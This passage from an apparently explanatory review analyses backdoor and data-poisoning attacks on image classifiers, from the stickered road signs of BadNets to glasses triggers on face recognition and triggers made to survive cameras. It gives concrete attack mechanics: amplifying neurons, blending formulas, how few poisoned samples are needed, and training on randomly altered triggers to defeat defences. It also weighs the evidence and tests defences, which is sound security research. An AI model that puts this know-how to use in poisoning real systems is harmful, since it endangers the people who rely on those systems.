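The difference in average activation between stickered and plain pictures was close to zero for most neurons. Three groups of neurons stood out, and Gu and colleagues write that these are active "if and only if" the sticker is present. Averages can't establish this, because a neuron with a high average on stickered pictures may still fire on some plain ones.

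Researchers still use the idea of backdoor neurons. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) judges defences by how many of the neurons most affected by the trigger they find. The idea may fit some kinds of network better than others. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied a newer design that cuts a picture into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers and passes information between patches. They point out that a feature in such a network can be spread thinly over many neurons instead of belonging to a particular one.

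They therefore computed the same average difference as above, but for all the activations of a layer together. The result is a vector, a direction in which the trigger shifts the network's internal state. To test whether the backdoor depends on this direction, they removed it from every weight matrix $W$ that could write to that state:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W,$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. After this change those layers can no longer push the state along $\hat r$. In 33 backdoored networks the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.0%. The networks covered several kinds of trigger, including the *BadNets* patch. The one kind of attack that survived the treatment used a faint picture blended into the whole image, and only on one of the three datasets.

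This is stronger evidence than a map of average activations, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and the behaviour changed with it. They needed to know the trigger to compute the direction, so they do not offer the method as a defence. In two smaller transformers with a patch trigger, they also found that information about the trigger stayed with the individual patches until the last few layers, and only then reached the part of the network that gathers information for the final answer. The 2017 sign detector has a very different design, but its clearest trace of the sticker was also in a late layer.

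### From American signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues intervened on their backdoor neurons to strengthen the attack, as part of a test of transfer learning. They imagined a user who downloads the backdoored detector for American signs and adapts it to Swedish signs, which the Swedish dataset sorts into five categories. The user keeps all the convolutional layers and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The backdoor neurons are in a convolutional layer, so the retraining doesn't change them. The researchers confirmed that these neurons still responded to the sticker in the Swedish network.

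The backdoor neurons are no longer connected to a particular answer. The new layers were trained on images without stickers, so they have not learned how to respond when these neurons fire. The unfamiliar activity causes them to make more mistakes.

To increase the disturbance, the attacker can amplify the backdoor neurons before publishing the network. A neuron in this layer computes $\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the output of the layer before, $w$ the neuron's weights and $b$ a constant called the bias. If the attacker multiplies both $w$ and $b$ by a factor $k$, the result is

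$$\max\big(0,\; k(w \cdot h + b)\big) = k \cdot \max\big(0,\; w \cdot h + b\big),$$

so the neuron fires $k$ times as strongly whenever it fires at all, and stays at zero whenever it was at zero before. Gu and colleagues tried factors up to 100.

| Swedish network derived from | Accuracy on plain signs | Accuracy on stickered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored network, not amplified | 74.9% | 61.6% |
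| Backdoored network, $k = 10$ | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored network, $k = 20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored network, $k = 50$ | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored network, $k = 100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

In their abstract, Gu and colleagues write that the backdoor survives retraining and lowers accuracy by an average of 25% when the trigger is present. That figure is for a backdoor amplified by a factor of 20, though readers could easily take it for the effect of the ordinary backdoor. The amplified network scores 45.1% on stickered signs, 25.1 points below the clean network's 70.2%. Without amplification, the gap is 8.6 points. The unamplified backdoor lowers accuracy by 13.3 points compared with the same network's score on plain signs, but a clean network also loses 2.5 points when a sticker covers part of the sign.

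BadNets reports that the amplified attack lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but its table shows a larger drop. At $k = 20$ the network classifies 68.3% of plain signs correctly, 4.4 points less than the network without a backdoor and 6.6 less than the unamplified backdoored network. Accuracy does fall by 3 points between $k = 10$ and $k = 20$, but both of those networks are amplified.

Accuracy on plain signs falls steadily as $k$ rises, by more than 15 points in all, so at least some of the backdoor neurons must respond to ordinary Swedish signs as well as to the sticker. If they fired only in the presence of the sticker, their activations on the Swedish user's clean pictures would be zero. Amplifying zero gives zero, so the retraining would go the same way as before and accuracy would not fall.

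The figures for individual classes make the unamplified result look less secure. Gu and colleagues say that the honest network shows no similar drop on stickered signs. This is true on average, but on Swedish warning signs the honest network's accuracy falls from 68.1% to 50.8%, not much less than the backdoored network's fall from 63.5% to 40.9%. The backdoor shows most clearly in the "mandatory" class, where the honest network loses 4.8 points and the backdoored one loses 22.3. But the two networks differ by almost 14 points even on plain mandatory signs (55.3% for the honest network and 69.0% for the backdoored one), and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor should help with those. With only one network of each kind, some of the 8.6-point gap could be chance. The steep decline under amplification is better evidence that the neurons matter.

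The researchers also do not report how accurately the amplified network still reads American signs. In the journal version, they require the published network to stay accurate on its original task, since a cautious user may test it before adapting it. If plain American signs slightly activate the backdoor neurons, as plain Swedish ones seem to, amplification would reduce accuracy on American signs too.

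Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Regula Sub-rosa* that transfer learning completely disrupts ordinary backdoors. The claim is too strong if the attacker only wants to cause mistakes, as the Swedish test shows. But it holds if the attacker wants a particular answer, because the user discards the layer that tied the trigger to a label.

Yao and colleagues got around this by tying the trigger to an earlier layer. Suppose the attacker expects a company to adapt a public face-recognition network to identify its staff, including a certain employee. He collects pictures of her and retrains the network so that any face with the trigger produces the same internal features as her face. Then he removes her name from the list of possible answers and publishes the network. When the company adds her as a class and retrains the last layers on clean photographs, those layers learn to give her name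 whenever they receive her features. Because the trigger produces the same features, the company's own retraining completes the backdoor.

This attack needs more preparation than the sticky-note attack. The attacker must guess the future target and which layers the user will leave unchanged, and he computes the trigger's colours to suit the network, much as Liu and colleagues did. Yao and colleagues tried four defences. Only retraining several layers, rather than just the last, was effective, and it could lower accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues did not try a similar defence on their Swedish network, and left its convolutional layers as the attacker had delivered them.

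## Sunglasses as a key to a face-recognition system

In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the insider from the data team, and the system recognises faces at a company's door. They took 50 photographs of five people wearing their triggers, a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses, whereas Gu and colleagues reported one photograph of their trigger. Most of Chen and colleagues' results still come from edited image files.

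The faces came from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, which contains frames from 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, cropped so that the faces line up. After dropping everyone with fewer than 100 pictures, the researchers had 1,283 people and about 600,000 pictures. They set aside ten pictures of each person for testing. Most of the experiments used DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network that takes 47-by-55-pixel images as input. When trained on clean data, it classified 97.83% of the test faces correctly.

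That accuracy probably overstates how well the network would recognise people in a new setting, such as at a door. With about two videos per person, many test pictures must come from a video that also supplied training pictures, and so show the same face in the same light. The researchers also kept whichever version of the network scored best on the test set. Neither problem invalidates the comparison between clean and poisoned networks.

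### One photograph as the key

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger, or key. One is a single photograph, and the other is a pattern that anybody can wear.

With a single photograph $k$, the attacker wants the network to give the target's name for that picture and for slightly different versions of it. Chen and colleagues define these versions as

$$\Sigma(k) = \big\{\operatorname{clip}(k + \delta) \;:\; \delta \in [-5, 5]^{H \times W \times 3}\big\},$$

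where $H$ and $W$ are the picture's height and width and 3 is the number of colour channels. Each colour value lies between 0 and 255 and shifts by a random amount of at most 5, so a value of 200 might become 196 or 203. The clip function pulls any value that leaves the permitted range back to its edge.

In one trial, the key was a photograph of Kevin Satterfield and the target label was "Louisa Baileche". The researchers added five noisy copies of the photograph to the training set under her name, then tested the network on the original and 20 new noisy copies. The network identified all of them as Baileche with almost complete confidence. All ten such trials had a success rate of 100%, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

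Five samples are enough because the network has to memorise only one picture. The noise is meant to imitate the differences between cameras, but a second photograph of Satterfield would differ from the first by far more than five steps per value if he turned his head or the lighting changed. The trials therefore show that an attacker can get in by submitting nearly the same image file again, but not that he can get in by walking up to the camera.

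### Three ways to put a pattern on a face

A pattern key has to work on many different faces, so the attacker needs a rule for combining the pattern $k$ with any picture $x$. The simplest is to blend the two:

$$x' = \alpha \, k + (1 - \alpha)\, x.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pattern, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (nothing else visible). Suppose a pixel on someone's cheek has a red value of 200 and the pattern has 50 at the same place. With $\alpha = 0.2$ the result is $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 200 = 170$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ it is $0.02 \times 50 + 0.98 \times 200 = 197$, a change nobody would see. But blending alters every pixel in the picture, including the background, which a person standing in front of a camera can't do.

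The second method overlays an accessory. It replaces the pixels of the face with those of the glasses wherever the glasses cover it, and leaves the other pixels unchanged. The example pixel becomes 50 if it lies under the glasses and stays at 200 if it doesn't. The edited picture resembles a photograph of someone wearing the glasses, and the attacker can produce the same effect by putting on a real pair. But anyone who looks at the training pictures will also see the glasses.

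The third method, the nearly transparent glasses already mentioned, avoids this by blending the accessory only where it covers the face:

$$x'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha \, k_{ij} + (1 - \alpha)\, x_{ij} & \text{where the glasses cover the face,} \\ x_{ij} & \text{everywhere else.} \end{cases}$$

The example pixel has a value of 170 in training ($\alpha = 0.2$) and 50 at the door ($\alpha = 1$) if the glasses cover it. If they don't, its value is 200 in both cases.

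It may seem odd that a network trained on faint glasses should react to solid ones it has never seen. Rearranging the formula helps to explain it:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(k - x).$$

Blending moves each pixel part of the way from its value in the face towards its value in the glasses. The example pixel moves by 30 in training and by 150 at test time, five times as far in the same direction. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so the solid glasses change that sum five times as much as the faint ones. The effect does not scale so simply in later layers, but in the experiments a stronger pattern at test time always raised the success rate.

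### Faint patterns over the whole picture

For plain blending, Chen and colleagues used a cartoon of Hello Kitty and an image of random coloured dots. To measure success, they blended the pattern into every face in the dataset. Most of these faces were also in the training set under their correct names, so the pattern had to override what the network had learned about them.

| Pattern | Strength in training | Poisoned samples | Success at strength 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | Clean accuracy |
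|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not reported | 97.3% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 94.0% | 99.9% | not reported | 95.6% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | not reported | 97.7% |
| Random dots | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% | 97.8% |
| Random dots | 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Random dots | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
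| Random dots | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% | 97.7% |

The cartoon works at much lower strengths than the dots do, but it is also easier to see. At a strength of 0.2, it shows up like a watermark, while the dots are still hard to notice.

Training on a very faint pattern reduces clean accuracy. With 1,154 samples at a strength of 0.02, the network must separate clean faces from faces that differ by only a few steps per pixel, and clean accuracy falls by 2.2 points. With the same number of samples at 0.05, it falls by only 0.6 points. Training on fainter dots also makes the network more sensitive to faint dots later (44.9% against 14.2% in the column for 0.1). An attacker who can show the pattern at full strength doesn't need that sensitivity, and it makes accidental activation more likely.

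### Purple sunglasses and black frames

The researchers took pictures of purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses from the internet and tried each in several sizes. When they overlaid medium-sized glasses at full strength, 57 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate of around 90% with either pair. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

Faint glasses in training worked just as well for the purple sunglasses, with a success rate above 90% after 57 samples. (The researchers report this for the large and medium sizes in one passage and for the small and medium sizes in another, so only the medium size is certain.) The black frames did much worse. The attack succeeded on 7.25% of faces with large frames and 57 samples, and on 22.13% with medium frames and twice as many samples. It took 577 samples for every pair in every size to pass 90%.

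Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn than reading glasses because they cover more of the face around the eyes. This is plausible at low resolution, since the rim of a pair of reading glasses can be only a pixel or two wide in an image 47 pixels across. But medium black frames worked well at full opacity, so their small area can't be the whole explanation. At a fifth of that opacity, they are easy to confuse with eyebrows, shadows and the dark frames that some people in the dataset presumably wear. The attacker therefore has to choose between glasses that look ordinary when worn at the door and glasses that he can hide well in the training data.

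Other researchers have reproduced the digital attack. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, put sunglasses on pictures of 180 people from the same dataset. Their attack had a 100% success rate, and the network's accuracy on clean pictures was 97.8%. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, trained 50 DeepID networks on the same 1,283 people, using a different hat, mask, bow tie, fake moustache or pair of sunglasses as the trigger for each network. They blended the objects into the training pictures at strengths between 0.2 and 0.4. The average success rate was 99.19% and the lowest was 87.24%. They used 500 poisoned samples for each network, so their results confirm that accessories work as triggers but not that 57 samples are enough.

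### How many is 57?

The attack uses few samples relative to the 115,470 pictures in one epoch, or round of training. The sample counts of 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 are about 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that total.

But the network doesn't see all 600,000 pictures equally often. Some people have many more pictures than others, so Chen and colleagues drew 90 pictures of each person in every epoch, which gives $1{,}283 \times 90 = 115{,}470$. What the network learns about the target depends mainly on those 90. An average person has about 468 pictures, or 458 without the ten for testing. If the 57 poisoned samples join the target's pictures and the program draws from them all alike, they make up

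$$\frac{57}{458 + 57} \approx 11\%$$

of the pool, or about ten of the 90 pictures in each epoch. The researchers don't give this figure. It is an inference from their description of the sampling, and it varies with the target. For somebody with only 100 pictures to begin with, 57 poisoned samples would be nearly two fifths of the pool.

The samples' larger share of the target's pictures explains why so few of them have such an effect, but that share rises quickly when the attacker needs more. The faint black frames may require 577 samples, and more than half of an average target's pictures would then show somebody else.

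The target herself might then have trouble getting through the door. Clean accuracy would not reveal this, because only ten of the 12,830 test pictures are hers. If the network failed on all ten, its overall accuracy would drop by less than 0.08 percentage points, which is well within the normal variation between networks. Checking accuracy for each person would be more informative, and the employee might also report the problem.

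### Five friends in front of a camera

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues used an ordinary pair of black sunglasses and an ordinary pair of reading glasses with red frames. They photographed each of five friends from five angles in each pair, for a total of 50 pictures without digital editing.

The first experiment with these photographs used each of the 50 as a key on its own. Five poisoned samples gave a 100% attack success rate for every key, but the test pictures were again copies of the key with noise added.

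The test of the glasses as a pattern was more demanding. For each pair, the researchers left one friend out of the training set and used that friend's five photographs only for testing. They added the other four friends' 20 photographs to the training set under the target's name, along with 0 to 180 edited pictures, made by faintly blending a cut-out of the real glasses into faces from the YouTube dataset. They repeated the procedure until each friend had been left out once.

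Each person had only five test photographs, so the success rate could only be a multiple of 20%. The sunglasses reached 100% for two of the five friends after 40 poisoned samples (20 real and 20 edited). For the other three, the rate was still below 100% after 200 samples. The reading glasses were less reliable. After 80 samples, Chen and colleagues could claim only that the rate was at least 20% for every friend, or one photograph in five.

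"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" concludes that the attack works for any person from at least one angle, and that this makes it a severe threat. Five people are too few to support a conclusion about everyone. Even if it is right, the attacker has no copy of the network and can't find out in advance which angle will work. He would have to try several at the door, and whether he can depends on how the system treats failed attempts.

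Even a perfect score on five photographs leaves the true success rate uncertain, because a trigger that works in 55% of photographs has a one-in-twenty chance of working in all five. A single success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 70%. The photographs of one person are also not independent trials, since they show the same face and glasses and were probably taken on the same afternoon.

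Overlaying the glasses at full strength in the edited pictures, instead of faintly, raised the success rates, and 20 to 40 samples were often enough. But with the reading glasses, one friend reached a success rate of only 40% after 200 samples.

The attack succeeded on some photographs taken from so far to the side that little more than the arm of the glasses is visible. The researchers take this as evidence that the attack works from different camera angles. But the 20 real photographs in the training set also showed people from five angles, presumably much the same ones. The network may have learned what the glasses look like from those angles, and the attack could still fail from a new one.

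The faint version of the attack is also harder to hide here. Chen and colleagues found that it needed both real and edited pictures to succeed, and blending hides the glasses only in the edited ones. The 20 real photographs show four strangers in visible glasses, all labeled with one employee's name.

The result is harder to interpret because all 50 photographs show a friend wearing one of the two pairs, so the experiment didn't test how the network labels the friends without glasses. The real poisoned samples and the test photographs also came from the same small photo session, while the rest of the training set came from YouTube. In principle, the network could have learned to link the target with that session's camera or lighting. The weaker results with the reading glasses are evidence against this as the full explanation, because such a link would have helped both pairs equally.

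The network had also not been trained to recognize the friends, so it had no correct label for them. An insider who wants to pass as a colleague with access to more rooms is probably already in the system, and the trigger would have to override the insider's own label. Only the digital tests covered such people. *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020), a later and larger study with real objects, describes these first physical results as mixed.

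### The wrong pair of glasses

People would soon discover a backdoor that responded to any pair of glasses, because the system would misidentify employees who wore sunglasses. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their networks with wrong keys, including other pairs of sunglasses and reading glasses. The wrong keys had a success rate of 0% in every experiment, even though this test also counted identifications as the target with confidence below 0.85.

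The paper shows one wrong pair of sunglasses and one wrong pair of reading glasses as examples and doesn't report how many others were tested. Two pairs are too few to show how similar a wrong pair can be to the right one before the network accepts it.

Wenger and colleagues tested 15 other pairs of sunglasses on networks with a sunglasses backdoor, and only one pair ever activated it. Three people in their clean training data wore eyeglasses. When the researchers removed those three and retrained, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. If the training data includes several correctly labeled people in glasses, the network has to learn what distinguishes the attacker's pair; otherwise it can reduce the loss by responding to anything over the eyes. The 0% that Chen's group found may therefore be due in large part to ordinary glasses-wearers in the YouTube videos, and an insider who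 hasn't seen the victim's training data can't know whether it includes any.

The networks that Raj and colleagues trained were much less selective. The researchers collected a second set of 50 accessories, similar but not identical to the attacker's, such as another model of red sunglasses. For each network, a program searched for the accessory, position and size that made the network classify the most faces as the target. For 46 of the 50 networks, it found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of faces. Sometimes this accessory differed in kind or colour from the real trigger.

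This was a harsher test than putting on another pair of glasses, because the program could place each object wherever it was most effective. Some of the effect did not come from the backdoor. When the program searched over all possible names, it also found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of faces in half of the networks that had no backdoor. DeepID seems easy to mislead with pasted objects even without a backdoor.

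Raj and colleagues also trained more selective backdoors that require two accessories at once, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. The attack succeeded 99.95% of the time with both accessories and 1.2% of the time with only one. They assembled every batch of 32 training pictures themselves, including ten that showed both objects and ten that showed only one. An insider who only adds files to a folder can't control what goes into each batch.

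Another reason Chen and colleagues wanted the key to be secret was to stop anyone else from using the backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, dispute that secrecy can prevent this. They computed changes to images that made a smoothed version of a poisoned classifier give wrong answers, and a person then picked out conspicuous colours or cut out pieces of the resulting images. These worked as new triggers, and making them required neither the original trigger nor the training data. The method requires access to the classifier, such as a copy of the network, so someone who can only show their face to the system couldn't use it.

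### Three attempts at a defence

Chen and colleagues tested three simple defences against their own attacks. The first was to count the pictures under each name, since the attacker adds all his samples to one person. This failed because the counts in the YouTube data already vary widely, so 57 extra pictures don't stand out. Counting may still work when everyone has the same number of pictures. For example, if a company takes exactly 50 photographs of each new employee, one with 107 would be easy to spot.

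The second defence filters out unusual pictures. It computes the average $\bar{x}$ of all training pictures and deletes the 5% that lie farthest from it, measured by $\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2$. It deleted no poisoned samples, although deleting 5% of the pictures at random would on average have caught one in twenty of them. Faces differ so much in lighting, skin colour and pose that a faint pair of glasses hardly changes the distance. The researchers tested this filter on single-photograph keys and faint glasses, but did not report a result for solid sunglasses.

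The third defence is transfer learning from a clean network. The researchers used VGG-Face, which had been trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 celebrities. The researchers kept its first 37 layers fixed and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned dataset. When they trained this layer without the poison, the network was 99.56% accurate.

| Key | DeepID, all layers trained on poisoned data | VGG-Face, last layer only |
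|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 samples: 100% | 5 samples: 100% |
| Hello Kitty, blended | 230 samples: 95.7% | 1,154 samples: 92.7% |
| Random dots, blended | 115 samples: 97.4% | 11 samples: 99.9% |
| Purple sunglasses, overlaid | 57 samples: about 90% | 230 samples: 93.1% |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 57 samples: over 90% | 1,154 samples: 95.1% |

The sunglasses became harder to plant, while the random dots became much easier. A likely reason lies in what the last layer can and can't change. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features that the fixed layers produce for a picture. The last layer gives each person $y$ the score $w_y \cdot h(x) + b_y$, and training can adjust only the weights $w_y$ and the constants $b_y$. If the trigger changes the features by $d$, then the target $t$ gains

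$$(w_t - w_y) \cdot d$$

on the wearer's own name. The clean layers determine $d$, and the attacker can't enlarge it. A network that recognises celebrities with and without sunglasses should produce nearly the same features for both, which makes $d$ small. Dots all over the picture are unlike anything in its training data and may well cause a large change. Chen and colleagues didn't measure these features, so this remains a conjecture.

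They judge the defence to be of limited use because even 1,154 samples are few compared with the whole dataset. But the target has far fewer pictures of her own. By the same calculation as before, about seven in ten pictures under her name would show other people, and the insider could hardly hope that nobody would open the folder. The clean layers therefore did help against faint sunglasses in edited files.

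They did not help against the real glasses. For one friend with the reading glasses, the 20 real photographs alone were enough for 100% success on VGG-Face, whereas 200 samples had not been enough on DeepID. Another friend reached 80% with 40 samples. VGG-Face receives pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, about 19 times as many as DeepID, so the thin red frames may have been easier to detect. Each friend had five test photographs, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

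## Why a trigger can fail in front of a camera

A digital trigger reaches the network just as the attacker drew it. A camera has to capture a physical trigger through a lens and a sensor, and software then usually crops and resizes the picture. Each of these steps changes the pixels, so a network that has learned one version of the trigger may not respond to another.

### From the object to the pixels

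An object of width $W$ at a distance $Z$ from the camera covers about

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. Doubling the distance halves the width and leaves a quarter of the area. A 3-inch sticky note is a tenth as wide as a 30-inch stop sign, so it spans 4 pixels when the sign spans 40, and 2 when the sign spans 20. The network then has about 4 yellow pixels to work with instead of 16. For the Swedish dashboard camera mentioned earlier, the smaller sign would be roughly 64 metres away.

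The viewing angle changes the trigger's shape in the image. If the camera is 60 degrees off to the side, a flat note keeps its height but loses half its width. Glasses change more because they wrap around the head and the nose can hide part of the far lens.

A pixel records the average light from a small area, and the edges of the note rarely line up with the borders between pixels. If a yellow note measuring 2 by 2 pixels sits half a pixel out of line in both directions, only one pixel is pure yellow, and the eight around it mix yellow with the colours of the sign. Blur mixes the colours further. If the image slides sideways by 4 pixels while the shutter is open, no pixel gets more than half its colour from the note.

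A yellow note pasted digitally into photos of a sign can have the same colour at noon and at dusk, but a real note darkens in the shade along with the sign, and the camera then adjusts the exposure and colour balance.

Finally, a face-recognition system finds the face, crops it and resizes it. If the crop is off by 5% of its width, the glasses shift by about 11 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, or about 2 pixels in one 47 pixels wide.

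*CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on attacking object detectors, lists lighting, viewing angle and distance as the widely recognised obstacles to physical triggers. Experiments that vary one factor at a time suggest that some of these obstacles are much more serious than others.

### A trigger that never moves

Many early attacks used a static trigger, which looks the same and stays in the same position in every training and test image that contains it. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested what happens when the trigger changes slightly. They trained two common convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. Poisoned samples made up a quarter of the training set.

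The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its usual place, but fell below 50% when the square was moved by 2 or 3 pixels. *DETOUR* (2026) reports a similarly sharp drop on object detectors when the trigger appears far from its place in the training images.

Li and colleagues then kept the square in place and changed its grey pixels. Darker grey made the attack much less successful, while lighter grey made no difference. Lighter grey contrasts more with the black pixels beside it, and Chen and colleagues had found that a stronger pattern at test time helped the attack.

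The square's position can affect whether the trigger works because later layers can use the location of a filter's response, even though the filter itself slides across the whole image and should detect the square anywhere. The square was always in the same corner during training, so a network that relied on its position had no higher loss than one that didn't.

The way Li and colleagues prepared the pictures helped to keep the trigger in one place. Training programs commonly shift each picture by a few pixels at random, so that the network learns to ignore small differences in framing. Li and colleagues did this before they added the trigger, so the scene moved and the square didn't. An attacker who runs the training can choose that order. An insider who only supplies finished files has to add the trigger first, so if the victim's program then shifts those files, the trigger moves with the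 scene. A backdoor trained that way might tolerate small shifts better than this experiment suggests, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

Sensitivity to position can even help an attacker who edits image files. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the picture into blocks and place nearly invisible triggers in different blocks to produce different target labels. They leave gaps between the blocks so that random shifts during training are less likely to make the triggers overlap.

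Yin and colleagues also argue theoretically that an invisible trigger stops working once it moves to a place that doesn't overlap with its original position. They conclude that the target label's probability then falls below one half. That rules out the target label when there are only two classes, but with ten, a label can have the highest probability at 0.4, so the classifier could still choose the target.

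### Flipping and shrinking the picture

Li and colleagues concluded from the sensitivity of static triggers that a user can defend against them by altering every picture slightly before classifying it. This defence requires no clean data, no access to the network's parameters and almost no computing time.

The experiments used two alterations. Flip mirrors the picture from left to right. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture by a few pixels, then places it at random inside a black border that restores the original size. If ShrinkPad reduces a 32-by-32 picture to 28 by 28 pixels, the smaller picture can sit in 25 positions. Only one of them keeps the trigger in its corner, and the trigger is still smaller and blurred there.

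The tests covered three attacks: a black-and-white square at full opacity, the same square at 20% opacity, and a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger. Li and colleagues name the second after Chen and colleagues' blended attack, but a small, faint square is very different from a cartoon spread over the whole picture.

Shrinking the images by 4 pixels reduced the success rate of all three attacks to below 5% on both networks. It also lowered clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 87.6% on the VGG-19 network with the full-strength square and from 94.1% to 91.4% on the corresponding ResNet-34. Flipping the images lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduced the success rate of both squares to about 1%. It did nothing against the symmetrical trigger, which looks the same when flipped.

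Flipping images horizontally would probably do little against Chen and colleagues' attack, because a pair of glasses on a face looking straight at the camera is nearly symmetrical. Flipping is also a poor choice for road signs where an arrow's direction matters.

Changing the colours or adding noise did little to stop the trigger from working. On ResNet-34, Li and colleagues added enough random noise to lower clean accuracy to 36.4%, and the full-strength square still worked on every image. It also worked on every image after random changes to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation.

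The square in these later tests was black and white, with values of 0 and 255, which may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that a darker grey weakens the attack. The strongest darkening, by 40%, leaves the white pixels at 153, which is brighter than the grey of 128 in the first experiment. Lighting may therefore be a smaller obstacle than position for a trigger with strong contrast.

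### Training on a moving trigger

The second conclusion is a stronger attack. If the user may shift or shrink the picture, the attacker can train the network on triggers that have already been through such changes. Let $A_\phi$ be an alteration of the picture, where $\phi$ stands for its settings, such as the number of pixels to remove. With the same symbols as before, the attacker solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big[\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(A_\phi(T(x_j))),\, t\big)\Big],$$

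where $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ means the average over random choices of $\phi$. The network can no longer make the second term small by recognising the trigger in one exact place. Computing the full average would require training on every possible version of every picture, so the program simply picks one alteration at random for each poisoned sample. Li and colleagues used a random flip followed by ShrinkPad with up to 4 pixels.

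If the black border had appeared only in poisoned samples, it could itself have become a trigger, and the defence would then have activated the backdoor by adding a border. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the clean training images in the same way when they tested the attack against the defence. The attack success rates on VGG-19 were as follows.

| Attack | Training triggers | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
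|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, full strength | Static | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Square, full strength | Altered at random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square, 20% opacity | Static | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Square, 20% opacity | Altered at random | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label | Static | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label | Altered at random | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

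The strengthened attack defeats the defence almost completely, but the clean-label version becomes less reliable on unaltered test images. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fewer poisoned samples, since a trigger that varies takes more examples to learn.

The defender can shrink the picture by more than 4 pixels, which again sharply lowers the attack success rate. But the attacker can also train with a wider range. When Li and colleagues tried this with the two squares, the attacks still worked about 100% of the time against 4-pixel shrinking. Each extra pixel of shrinking also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The comparison doesn't include that accuracy for the strengthened networks, so it doesn't show how much the attacker's wider training lowers it, if at all.

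Li and colleagues also tested both versions with a camera. They printed CIFAR-10 pictures that already contained the full-strength square and photographed the prints at different distances. In every example they show, the network with the static trigger gave the true label, while the strengthened one gave "deer". Their shorter paper, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), concludes that static-trigger attacks are far less effective in the physical world.

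They show only a handful of photographs and give no success rate. The trigger was also part of a flat print, so it always had the same light and angle as the rest of the picture, which a sticker on a real object might not. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tested printed stickers and found that a *BadNets* trigger became much less effective when the sticker was at an angle or the target object was off-centre. That evidence also consists of example pictures, and the paper promotes a rival attack.

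### Black squares on a forehead

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to faces and did measure success rates. They retrained the last three layers of a 16-layer VGGFace network on 100 pictures of each of 100 people from the YouTube dataset that Chen and colleagues had used. Without a backdoor, the network's accuracy on clean images was 96.33%. The triggers were a black square 6 cm wide, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses, all real objects on a real face.

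In every round of training, each poisoned photograph had an even chance of staying as it was. Otherwise the program altered it in five ways:

- It scaled the picture to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size, to imitate distance.
- It turned the picture sideways or up and down by as much as 90 degrees, to imitate the viewing angle.
- It rotated the picture in its own plane, as when someone tilts their head.
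- It changed the brightness.
- It added random noise.

Xue and colleagues then photographed the attacker with each trigger in a "simple" scene under ideal conditions and in a "complex" one. They took 20 photographs for each setting and repeated the attack with five target people. The table gives the average success rates.

| Trigger | Simple scene, ordinary training | Simple scene, altered photographs | Complex scene, ordinary training | Complex scene, altered photographs |
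|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

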